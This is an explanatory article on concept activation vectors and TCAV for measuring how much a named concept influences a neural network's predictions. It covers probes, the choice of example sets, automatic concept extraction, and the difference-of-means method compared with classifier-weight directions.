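# Measuring a Concept's Influence on a Neural Network with Example Sets: Concept Activation Vectors and Related Methods

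## The question these methods ask, and the terms needed to follow them

Concept activation vectors let a person choose a property, illustrate it with examples, and measure how much a trained neural network's predictions respond to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, together with a scoring procedure called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

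The standard example is a zebra. Suppose an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories, labels a picture "zebra". It might have used the stripes, the horse-like outline, or the dry grass that often surrounds zebras in photographs. We can't tell which from the network's high accuracy, because any of these cues would give the right answer most of the time. Reading the program doesn't help either, because nobody wrote a rule about stripes; training adjusted millions of numbers until the answers came out right. Kim and colleagues proposed collecting photographs of striped things, which need not be zebras, and finding what they have in common inside the network. One can then check whether shifting the network's internal representation of a zebra photograph further toward what they share makes the network more likely to answer "zebra".

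In these methods, a concept is a property that a person can name and illustrate with examples, such as a texture like "striped", a clinical sign, or a social attribute like "female". It is defined by an example set, which contains positive examples that show the concept and negative examples that lack it or are random. The examples must be in the medium the network takes as input. Been Kim, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), gave "love" as a concept that would be very hard to use with an image classifier.

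### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which turns one list into another. The list a layer produces for an input is called that input's activation at that layer. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the activation at the end of the last main block has 100,352 numbers, with 2,048 at each position in a 7 by 7 grid.

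We can think of an activation as a point. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. The same arithmetic gives distances and directions in a space with 100,352 dimensions. Each photograph then has a position in the layer's activation space, and "towards the striped things" can be a direction in that space, as "north" is on a map.

The final layer produces one raw score for each class, called the logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. TCAV uses the logits. The probability of "zebra" can go up just because the logit for "horse" went down. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had already used logits instead of probabilities to generate images showing what a network associates with a class.

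Two more terms are needed, "linear classifier" and "gradient". A linear classifier multiplies each number in a point's list by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. This draws a flat boundary through the space (a straight line on paper, a plane in a room) that separates two groups of points as far as possible. The direction at right angles to the boundary leads most directly from one side to the other. A gradient lists how fast a calculation's output changes when each input number alone increases slightly. It also determines how fast the output changes for a small step in any direction, including one that changes thousands of numbers together.

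### Where a network looked, and what it looked for

Before TCAV, the usual way to explain an image classifier was to highlight the pixels that mattered most. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel of a photograph and displayed the result as a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would affect the logit most. Their justification starts from a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. Close to a particular image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are given by the gradient. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network and needs no labels beyond the class names.

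If the map for a zebra photograph lights up over the animal's flank, the dry-grass theory becomes less likely. But the map does not show what about the flank mattered, which could be the stripes, the contrast of black against white or the curve of the belly. The map also covers only one photograph. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures in which the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a person would have to look through many maps and form an impression, with no way to direct the method to ears in particular. Kim made a similar complaint in the Quanta interview, saying that people describe a dog by its puffy hair, not by the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

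A concept score, by contrast, is a single number for a named concept across all the photographs of a class, and it contains no information about location. It also covers only concepts that someone thought to test, whereas a saliency map can reveal something unexpected, such as a bright patch in the corner where a photographer's watermark sits.

The reliability of the maps was also in doubt. Kim and colleagues cite work in which networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks, and in their own experiment, people who relied on saliency maps did barely better than guessing. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still recommend such methods only for triage, debugging and first audits, partly because different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Gradients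 are still useful, however. TCAV also relies on a gradient of the logit, but takes it with respect to a layer's activation and measures it along a direction that represents a concept.

### Encoded and used

The zebra question has two parts. The first is whether someone could tell from the network's activations that a photograph had stripes in it, and the second is whether the "zebra" output depends on that information. A network *encodes* a concept if someone can read the concept from its activations, and *uses* the concept if its prediction depends on that information.

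The standard tool for testing what a network encodes is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of an already trained network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because they can measure a network at many places without affecting it. They trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the network's own image classes, and the error fell from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent at the last block. They noted that researchers could also train a probe to predict a factor that the network was never trained to output.

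In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network designed to recognise handwritten digits. Its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. This result is a reason for caution, because it shows that a probe can do very well on a network that has learned nothing and whose own answers are useless.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes can detect a concept that does not help a network do its task. The networks were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training set contained only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 in all, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent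 for guessing. When the networks were trained on an equal amount of ordinary text with mixed tenses, the probes scored 80 to 83 percent.

Much of that tense information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent, still above chance. The past-tense experiment shows that the networks had no reason to use tense, but not that they didn't use it. Showing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

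In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features, then compared the features that a truthfulness probe relies on with those that drive the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 percent. Removing features that mattered to both changed the output in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. Sampling noise may be part of the reason. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that noise alone can make a direction the network ignores correlate slightly with the target, and that a probe with no penalty on large weights can end up favouring such directions.

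The size of the gap varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions found by a linear method revealed a word's category and also had a fair amount of control over the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the directions often revealed the category but had rather little control over predictions. So we can't assume from a concept being readable either that the model uses it or that it doesn't. A failed linear probe is also only weak evidence that information is absent, since the information may be there in a form that no flat boundary can pick out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a curved probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones did.

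In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to the experimental setup. Researchers first train the network for its own task, then train the probe on the network's activations without involving the network's predictions. According to Belinkov, early researchers largely assumed that the network uses the information the probe finds.

Anyone deciding whether a network is safe to rely on needs to know which concepts it uses, not just which it encodes. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) mentions skin-cancer classifiers that relied on surgeons' skin markings or on band-aids instead of on the lesion. Such features are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the training data but are not a sound reason for the prediction. Encoding the presence of a band-aid does no harm if the classifier ignores it, but a classifier that uses it will fail when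 the band-aids are absent. The auditing dataset is the set of labelled inputs used to check whether a network relies on shortcuts, and it can differ from the training data.

### Where TCAV came from and what it was meant to do

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept is older than TCAV and became widely known through work on words. In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, a program that turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that appear around it. Simple arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) recounts that if you take the vector for "woman", subtract "man" and add "king", the nearest word is "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" thus behaves like a direction for gender, although the program was never given labels for gender. *Man is to Computer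 Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found that roughly the same difference separates the two occupations in its title. A concept direction could therefore reveal an association that a model had learned and its makers did not want.

Kim and colleagues combined these ideas. They trained a linear classifier, as in probing, kept the direction it defined, and used a gradient to measure how the network's output changes along that direction. They credit Nicholas Carlini, who had trained linear classifiers to find concepts that were not among a network's classes. Their paper, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), was formally published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July of that year.

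The method has four aims. It should require little or no expertise in machine learning. It should work with any concept, including ones that nobody had in mind when the network was trained. It should work on a trained network without retraining or altering it, and it should give a single number for a whole class instead of a separate explanation for every image.

The requirement to leave the network unchanged was practical. Other researchers build networks that are interpretable from the start. Kim did not dispute the value of that work, but told Quanta that Google already had many models in use whose builders had never considered interpretability. People tend not to welcome an offer to replace a model that works. To explain why the method should accept any concept, Kim described a doctor treating diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, who already had hypotheses about what a diagnostic model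 might be doing and was delighted at the chance to test them.

A person first collects positive examples of the concept, here photographs of striped things, and random photographs as negatives, then records the network's activations for both sets at one chosen layer. The person trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each photograph of a zebra, the concept sensitivity, calculated from a gradient, is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the photograph's activation moves slightly along the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs whose concept sensitivity is positive. It counts as a finding only if it differs reliably from one half across repeats with new random photographs.

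A score of 0.9 therefore means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for nine in ten zebra photographs. It does not mean that stripes account for 90 percent of the prediction. In the Quanta interview, Kim described the score as how much the probability of a prediction increases. That description is easier to grasp, but the score does not measure the size of the increase. A concept that raises every photograph's logit very slightly still scores 1.0.

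Recent authors disagree about how far this answers the question about use. Rane and colleagues describe concept activation vectors as an attempt to close the gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses, since the score is computed with the network's own gradient. Barez and colleagues group them with probes, among the methods that generally supply no causal evidence. Both have a point. The gradient comes from the layers that produce the prediction, which an ordinary probe never uses. But the direction comes from a classifier trained only on the example photographs, with no information about the prediction. If most of the striped things in those photographs happen to be shirts, the concept vector will point partly towards clothing, and the score for "striped" will partly measure the influence of shirts. This is a case of entanglement, in which one concept's vector also carries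 information about another.

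## Choosing the examples that define a concept

A linear classifier separates two sets of activations by whatever differs between them, so if the photographs chosen for "striped" show striped shirts, the resulting vector can also represent clothing. The calculation never uses the word "striped", which is only a person's label for one of the sets. The photographs therefore define the concept, and a badly chosen set produces a vector for something else under the same label.

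### Positive examples

Ideally, the positive examples have one property in common and vary in every other way. This is easy to arrange with artificial pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called Elements, in which each picture contains four simple shapes in various colours and textures. In the positive examples for "red", all four objects are red, and their shapes and textures are random. Photographs take more work, because someone defining "striped" has to look for tigers, awnings and deckchairs as well as shirts.

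The set of examples can be small. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 photographs of each concept from an image search engine. They found that the concept "arms" was more important to the class than the others they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which researchers generated a picture of a dumbbell from a network, and the picture included an arm holding it.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, measured the effect of the number of examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Vectors built from 10 positive and 10 negative examples had an average similarity of 0.55 to the activations of new examples of their concept. The average rose to 0.68 with 50 of each and 0.71 with 200 of each, so most of the improvement came by 50. Adding examples doesn't help if they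 all have the same flaw. If every photograph chosen to define stripes shows a striped shirt, even a thousand of them will define striped shirts instead.

### What the negative examples contribute

The negative examples are usually random inputs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes drawing them uniformly from the network's training data. The number of random inputs affects how much the vector changes from one draw to the next. The alternative is to use examples of contrasting concepts. For "striped", Kim and colleagues suggest photographs of dotted and meshed textures. They call the result a relative concept vector and intended it for related concepts whose ordinary vectors overlap, such as brown hair and black hair.

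The simplest way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives. Suppose striped photographs have an average activation of *p* + *s*, where *p* is the network's response to any repeating pattern and *s* is specific to stripes. Dotted photographs average *p* + *d*, meshed ones *p* + *m*, and random ones roughly zero. With random negatives, the vector is roughly *p* + *s*. With equal numbers of dotted and meshed negatives, *p* cancels out and the vector is *s* − (*d* + *m*)/2.

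Suppose a network's zebra logit rises equally for any busy pattern, striped or not. Zebra photographs will have a positive concept sensitivity along the first vector, so "striped" gets a high TCAV score. Their sensitivity along the second vector is zero. Someone who wants to know whether the network distinguishes stripes from other textures needs the second vector.

If dots and mesh lower the "zebra" logit, the logit rises along the relative vector *s* − (*d* + *m*)/2 even when stripes have no effect. A high relative score also doesn't show that texture matters more than the animal's outline, because outlines weren't in the comparison. Many of the results that Kim and colleagues report, including the one for zebras, are relative scores, so a reader needs to know which concepts were compared before interpreting them.

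Elisha and colleagues take 100 negatives for each vector from the examples of other concepts. They report that the vectors improve if they exclude concepts that resemble the target, which keeps shared parts like *p* in the vector and makes it better for identifying examples of the target. For a relative vector, Kim and colleagues instead include similar concepts as negatives, which removes the shared parts and makes the vector better for telling those concepts apart.

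Negatives can also make vectors for unrelated concepts look alike. If two concepts share an unusual negative set, both vectors contain the same subtracted part. This may be why Nicolson and colleagues found similar vectors for opposite clinical signs when they audited a melanoma classifier, using images without each sign as negatives.

### Examples that share a position

Example photographs can share a feature that a person looking through them would hardly notice. If the photographs chosen to define "stripes" always have the stripes on the left, the vector will represent "stripes on the left".

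This happens because a convolutional network, the usual type of image model at the time of TCAV, arranges its activations in a grid, such as the 7 by 7 grid in ResNet-50. Each position corresponds roughly to a region of the photograph. The concept vector has one entry for every number in the activation, so each entry also belongs to a position. When stripes appear only on the left, nothing on the right helps the classifier separate the two sets, so the entries for the right side stay close to zero.

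Nicolson and colleagues check whether a concept vector depends on location using what they call spatial norms. Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared vector entries at one grid position, and together the norms form a map of where the vector is large. Positions where the norm is near zero contribute almost nothing to the concept sensitivity, so a TCAV score computed with a "stripes on the left" vector largely leaves out the right half of every zebra photograph.

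They tested the maps on Elements by restricting objects to one side, and on photographs by greying out either the middle or the edges. In both cases, the norms were largest roughly where the concept had been. Ordinary striped examples gave a flat map only after averaging over many vectors trained with different random negatives, because each vector had its own uneven pattern. Someone who trains only one vector may therefore get a positional bias that nobody put into the examples.

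The same effect is useful for testing whether a network is translation invariant, meaning that it responds to something in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The test compares the scores of two vectors for the same concept, one built from examples on the left and the other from examples on the right. Nicolson and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the scores for left-hand stripes and left-hand triangles were high, but the scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of vectors trained on random images.

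That network was meant to be sensitive to position. More surprisingly, the comparison also found differences in a standard ResNet-50. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept's score fell on opposite sides of the random baseline depending on whether the examples showed the concept at the edges or in the middle. Spatial norms aren't available for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, but its scores still varied with position, though much less than the convolutional network's.

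### Labelled collections and hand-picked photographs

Collecting hundreds of photographs for every concept takes a lot of work, so most researchers start from a collection that someone else has labelled. The most common is Broden, which combines four image datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts, covering objects, their parts, colours, scenes and textures. Kim and colleagues used Broden, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs sorted into classes), a collection of labelled faces and a search engine. Collections of faces need particular care, since they may represent some groups of people poorly.

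A correctly labelled example can also show other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues compared the concept vectors they had built for ResNet-50 and found that the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedges in the example photographs stood next to a path or a road. Hand-picked photographs can have the same problem. Nicolson and colleagues took their examples of "anemone" from test photographs of the ImageNet class "anemone fish", so the vector may well partly represent the fish.

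Comparing vectors in this way is an easy check. Kim and colleagues also suggest ranking new photographs by their similarity to the vector and looking at the top of the list. When they ranked photographs of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the first three showed pinstripes, so the examples of chief executives had evidently defined a style of dress as well as a job.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of collection matters by keeping the network fixed and changing only the source of the examples. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The examples came from two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections, the study trained one vector on each collection and compared the two vectors.

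Each vector did well on its own collection. The probability that the classifier ranked a random image with the concept above a random image without it averaged 92 percent on ADE20k and 88 percent on Pascal, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock". The two vectors for "bag" were about as different as two random directions, whose similarity would also be close to zero in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

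Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the collections causes the difference. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images, for example, so the collections differ both in the surroundings of a typical dog and in the typical image without one. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In a space with so many dimensions, many different boundaries separate the same two sets almost equally well, so two vectors trained on separate halves of one collection would also differ somewhat. Comparing such vectors would show how much of the difference comes from the collections themselves.

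Other methods have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the network's predictions with a weighted sum of concept labels. The top concepts for the class "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A third method names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them most. For 60 of 123 neurons, the two datasets produced very different names. One neuron was named after pool tables with ADE20k and after horses with Pascal.

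They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but admit that this is hard because so few labelled collections exist. The advice is sensible for explaining how a network behaves on familiar inputs. An auditor who wants to know how it will behave in a new hospital or country has reason to use examples from there too, and should treat the two results as describing different populations. Accidental differences between collections can alter the result, and so can small, deliberate changes to the examples.

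### Finding concepts automatically

All of this requires someone to think of the concept first. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people may not think of the right concepts, and proposed a method called ACE that extracts candidate concepts from the images of a class.

ACE starts with 50 photographs of the class, say police vans. It cuts each photograph up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, along boundaries of colour and brightness, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture. It enlarges every piece to the network's input size and records its activation. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pieces into 25 groups with similar activations, and ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each group. It discards groups that come from only a few photographs, such as patches of the grass beside one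 van. ACE uses each remaining group as a positive example set and computes its TCAV score.

ACE's groups looked coherent to people. Thirty participants saw sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's groups and 97 percent of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less on what to call the groups. When they described a group in one word, an average of 56 percent chose the most common word or a synonym. A person therefore still has to decide which concept the examples ACE supplies represent.

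The best-known finding of Ghorbani and colleagues is that the players' jerseys were the most important concept for the basketball class, ahead of the ball. They looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. A person listing concepts to test for "basketball" could easily have left jerseys out. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted image pieces from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network still classified more than 80 percent of these collages correctly, which suggests that the arrangement of the parts mattered little for those classes.

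ACE sometimes returns near-duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, and it can find only concepts that occupy a patch of the image. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*. In factory inspection, whether a metal part is defective may depend on the size of a hole, and ACE destroys that information by enlarging every piece. Cutting along edges also removes the context around a defect, and padding an irregular piece adds borders that were not in the photograph.

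Their alternative cuts the image into squares, keeps the squares that a saliency map marks as important, and repeats each one in a grid to fill the frame. A hole then keeps its true size, although the network receives a whole grid of holes. The method also can't turn anything the saliency map misses into a concept.

Elisha and colleagues' ConEx, a current version of the idea, starts by having the language model GPT-4o list visible attributes for each class, such as "red shoulder patches" for the red-winged blackbird. A second model, GroundedSAM, then searches photographs of the class for regions that match each phrase. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15 percent of the photographs and pass a 20 percent threshold for how well the matched regions overlap the object. This produced 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, each already named.

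ConEx builds its vectors from the segments instead of whole photographs. In a convolutional network, it masks out the surroundings at every layer. It adds padding only at the first layer, where it fills a narrow border around the segment with the average of neighbouring pixels from inside the segment. Elisha and colleagues compared these vectors with vectors built from full photographs containing the concept. The average similarity to new examples was 0.68 for segments and 0.59 for full photographs, though the new examples were also segments, which favours the first method. But the segment vectors also aligned better with the gradient of the class logit, which supports the idea that backgrounds dilute a vector. In a study with 58 participants, people matched a highlighted concept to the correct group of examples 72 percent of the time with ConEx and 58 percent with ACE.

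ConEx, however, is less useful than ACE for finding shortcuts. ACE starts from the photographs, so it can find a feature that nobody would have thought to list. ConEx starts from a language model's list of what a class is supposed to look like, which is unlikely to include a watermark that one photographer left on every picture of a horse. The overlap threshold then disfavors attributes in the background. Elisha and colleagues also warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

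### Which concepts to test, and how many to report

A large supply of labelled concepts creates a temptation to use them all. Ramaswamy and colleagues give two reasons not to.

Many concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict Broden's concepts from the activations of a ResNet-18, and compared their accuracy with the scene classifier's. They used a measure of ranking quality that is adjusted to make rare and common categories comparable, and a perfect score is 100 percent. The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. The gap was wider in a collection of bird photographs, with 2.3 percent for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9 percent for the species.

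Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at explanations from a method that breaks each prediction down into concept vectors. The method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3 percent, by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five scored lower, from 39.9 percent for toilet down to 9.6 percent for screen door. If the network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it is doubtful that it first detects a toilet and then uses that to classify the room as a bathroom, as the explanation suggests. The researchers conclude that a correct explanation can only use concepts that are easy to learn.

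This goes a little too far, because several weak signals can add up to a strong one. A network that only weakly detects a toilet, a shower and a bathtub may still identify a bathroom with high confidence. But the result is a good reason to test the classifier behind a concept vector on new examples, and to distrust the score for a concept that the classifier can barely detect.

The other limit comes from the people using the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten photographs. Some participants ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present in each photograph, then used scores calculated from their ticks to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. Others saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

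| What participants saw | Share of present concepts they recognised | Correct guesses of the prediction | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With longer lists, participants took more time and missed more concepts, and their guesses were no better. Even the shortest list was only slightly better than the example photographs, and individual results varied so widely (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points) that a five-point difference means little.

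Participants also saw how many predictions the explanations of each length got right, then chose the length they preferred. Most (82 percent) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose an upper limit of 32. This limit is approximate because participants could not choose a number between 32 and 64. They also knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The study used explanations that add up many concepts, whereas TCAV tests each concept separately. An auditor can compute hundreds of TCAV scores but has to choose carefully which few to show to a doctor or a manager.

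## Turning the examples into a direction inside the network

The researcher next runs the example photographs through the network and records each one's activation at one layer. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional network's grid of activations into a single list, which has 100,352 entries at the end of ResNet-50. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,049,600 entries for EVA-02-L/14, a large vision transformer. Sixty striped photographs and sixty random ones become 120 points in a space with far more dimensions than points. Each layer has its own space, so studying five layers requires five concept vectors.

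The linear classifier gives each activation *a* the score *w* · *a* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w* · *a* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive score means "striped", a negative one means "random", and the boundary is the set of points that score zero. A step from one boundary point to another leaves the score unchanged, so the dot product of *w* with that step is zero. Two directions with a dot product of zero are at right angles, so *w* is at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction the method needs. After making sure that *w* points towards the concept's side, the method divides it by its length to get a vector of length 1.

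Many boundaries can usually separate the two sets, and different classifiers find different ones. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine by default, and the official code also offers logistic regression. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest empty margin around it, though the usual version allows a few points inside the margin but penalizes them. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and finds the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible.

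### The difference of means

The difference of means gives a direction without a classifier. It is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* credits Martin with proposing it in 2019.

The same vector has since appeared under several names. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a pattern-based vector, or PatternCAV. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) uses it under the name SignalCAV, and Schmalwasser and colleagues call theirs FastCAV. Their formulas differ, but algebra shows that all three vectors point in the same direction.

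Suppose there are *n*₊ positive and *n*₋ negative examples, with average activations *m*₊ and *m*₋. The difference of means is *m*₊ − *m*₋. FastCAV instead subtracts the average of all the examples, *m*, from the positive average. Since *m* = (*n*₊*m*₊ + *n*₋*m*₋)/(*n*₊ + *n*₋), this works out as

*m*₊ − *m* = [*n*₋/(*n*₊ + *n*₋)] × (*m*₊ − *m*₋).

The fraction in front is positive, so it changes only the vector's length. With sets of equal size, the FastCAV vector is half as long as the difference of means before Schmalwasser and colleagues rescale it to length 1.

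PatternCAV comes from a regression. Give every positive example the label *t* = 1 and every negative example *t* = 0, and ask how much each entry of the activation changes, on average, when the label goes from 0 to 1. The answer is the covariance of the entry with the label, divided by the variance of the label. If *p* is the fraction of examples that are positive, the covariance is the average of (*a* − *m*)(*t* − *p*) over all the examples. The deviations *a* − *m* add up to zero, so the part with −*p* drops out and only the positive examples contribute:

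covariance = *p*(*m*₊ − *m*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₊ − *m*₋).

The variance of the label is *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing the covariance by it leaves exactly *m*₊ − *m*₋. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines PatternCAV directly as the difference of means. SignalCAV is the same covariance divided by the same variance. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the covariance doubles and the variance quadruples, so the vector is half as long.

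The length of the concept vector doesn't affect a TCAV score. The score counts how many concept sensitivities are positive, and multiplying the vector by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

### Why a classifier's weights can point elsewhere

In a simple example, each of a layer's activations is a pair of numbers. Three examples of a concept have the activations (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and three random examples have (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The two numbers in each random activation are equal, and each concept activation is one of these pairs with 1 added to its first number. So the concept raises the first number by 1, and something unrelated, say the brightness of the photograph, raises or lowers both numbers together.

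The concept examples average (1, 0) and the random examples average (0, 0). Their difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept's effect.

The maximum-margin classifier gives the direction (1, −1)/√2, which is 45 degrees away from the difference of means. The concept's points lie on one diagonal line and the random points on a parallel one. The widest margin is the strip between the two lines, and the classifier's direction is perpendicular to that strip.

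| Example set | Activations | First number only | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | (−1, −2), (1, 0), (3, 2) | −1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Random | (−2, −2), (0, 0), (2, 2) | −2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The classifier gives the second number as much weight as the first, although the concept doesn't affect the second number. That number measures brightness, so subtracting it from the first cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for every concept example and 0 for every random one. The difference of means doesn't cancel the brightness, so the two sets overlap along that direction, and a threshold halfway between their averages misclassifies two of the six points. The classifier's direction is better for detecting the concept, but a step along it lowers the second number, which adding the concept would leave unchanged.

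Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014, and Pahde and colleagues applied their analysis to concept vectors. They call everything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept a distractor, including both other concepts and noise. They also derived how far the noise tilts the weights. If the shared noise lies along the diagonal with a variance of 1, and each number also has independent noise with a variance of *σ*², the second number gets a weight of −0.5/(*σ*² + 0.5) for each unit of weight on the first. With no independent noise, this weight is −1, as in the example. As the independent noise increases, the subtraction helps less and the weights turn back towards (1, 0).

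A change of units has a similar effect. If one entry of every activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the concept's effect on that entry and the corresponding entry of the difference of means also become 1,000 times larger. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights instead divides that entry's weight by 1,000, because a smaller weight now produces the same score. Rescaling all the entries to a common range first reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute concept vectors often skip this step.

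The difference of means cancels out features other than the concept only if they are unrelated to the labels. If the positive photographs were brighter on average than the negative ones, the vector would include brightness. Likewise, if the positive examples of stripes were all shirts and the negative examples were not, the vector would include shirts too.

### Experiments on the two kinds of vector

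To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues put concepts into the images so that they would know each concept's true direction. They printed a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer collection and brightened 20 percent of one class in a set of children's hand X-rays. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular wing or beak. For every image they could make a copy that differed only in the concept, and they used the difference between the network's activations for the two versions as the true direction.

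The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is the same trade-off as in the two-number example. The comparison favors the difference of means, because the true direction is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. That seems fair here, since TCAV is used to ask what would happen to the prediction if the photograph had more of the concept.

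The choice of vector also affected the scores. In a simulation with activations of two numbers each, Pahde and colleagues built a model that was insensitive to the concept. Its measured sensitivity along the difference of means was always zero, which is correct, but along the concept classifier's weights it depended on the angle of the noise. With the cartoon birds, the networks had to use the defining part because all the other parts were random. The difference of means gave scores as far from one half as possible in all three networks. Classifier weights did the same in ResNet-18 but gave scores closer to one half in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

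In a further test, the networks were retrained with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector, to stop them from using a timestamp as a shortcut. Before retraining, 62 percent of the relevance that a saliency method assigned in VGG16 fell on the timestamp. Retraining reduced this share to 26 percent when the concept vector was the difference of means, and to 55 percent when it was the support vector machine's weights. Neither vector made much difference in the other two networks. In ResNet-18, for example, the share fell from 30 percent to 28 or 29 percent, depending on the vector. A more accurate direction therefore does not guarantee that retraining will remove the shortcut.

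Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for some methods, but they expect classifier weights to work better for methods that use concept vectors to decide whether a concept is present in an image.

### Speed, and how much the choice matters in practice

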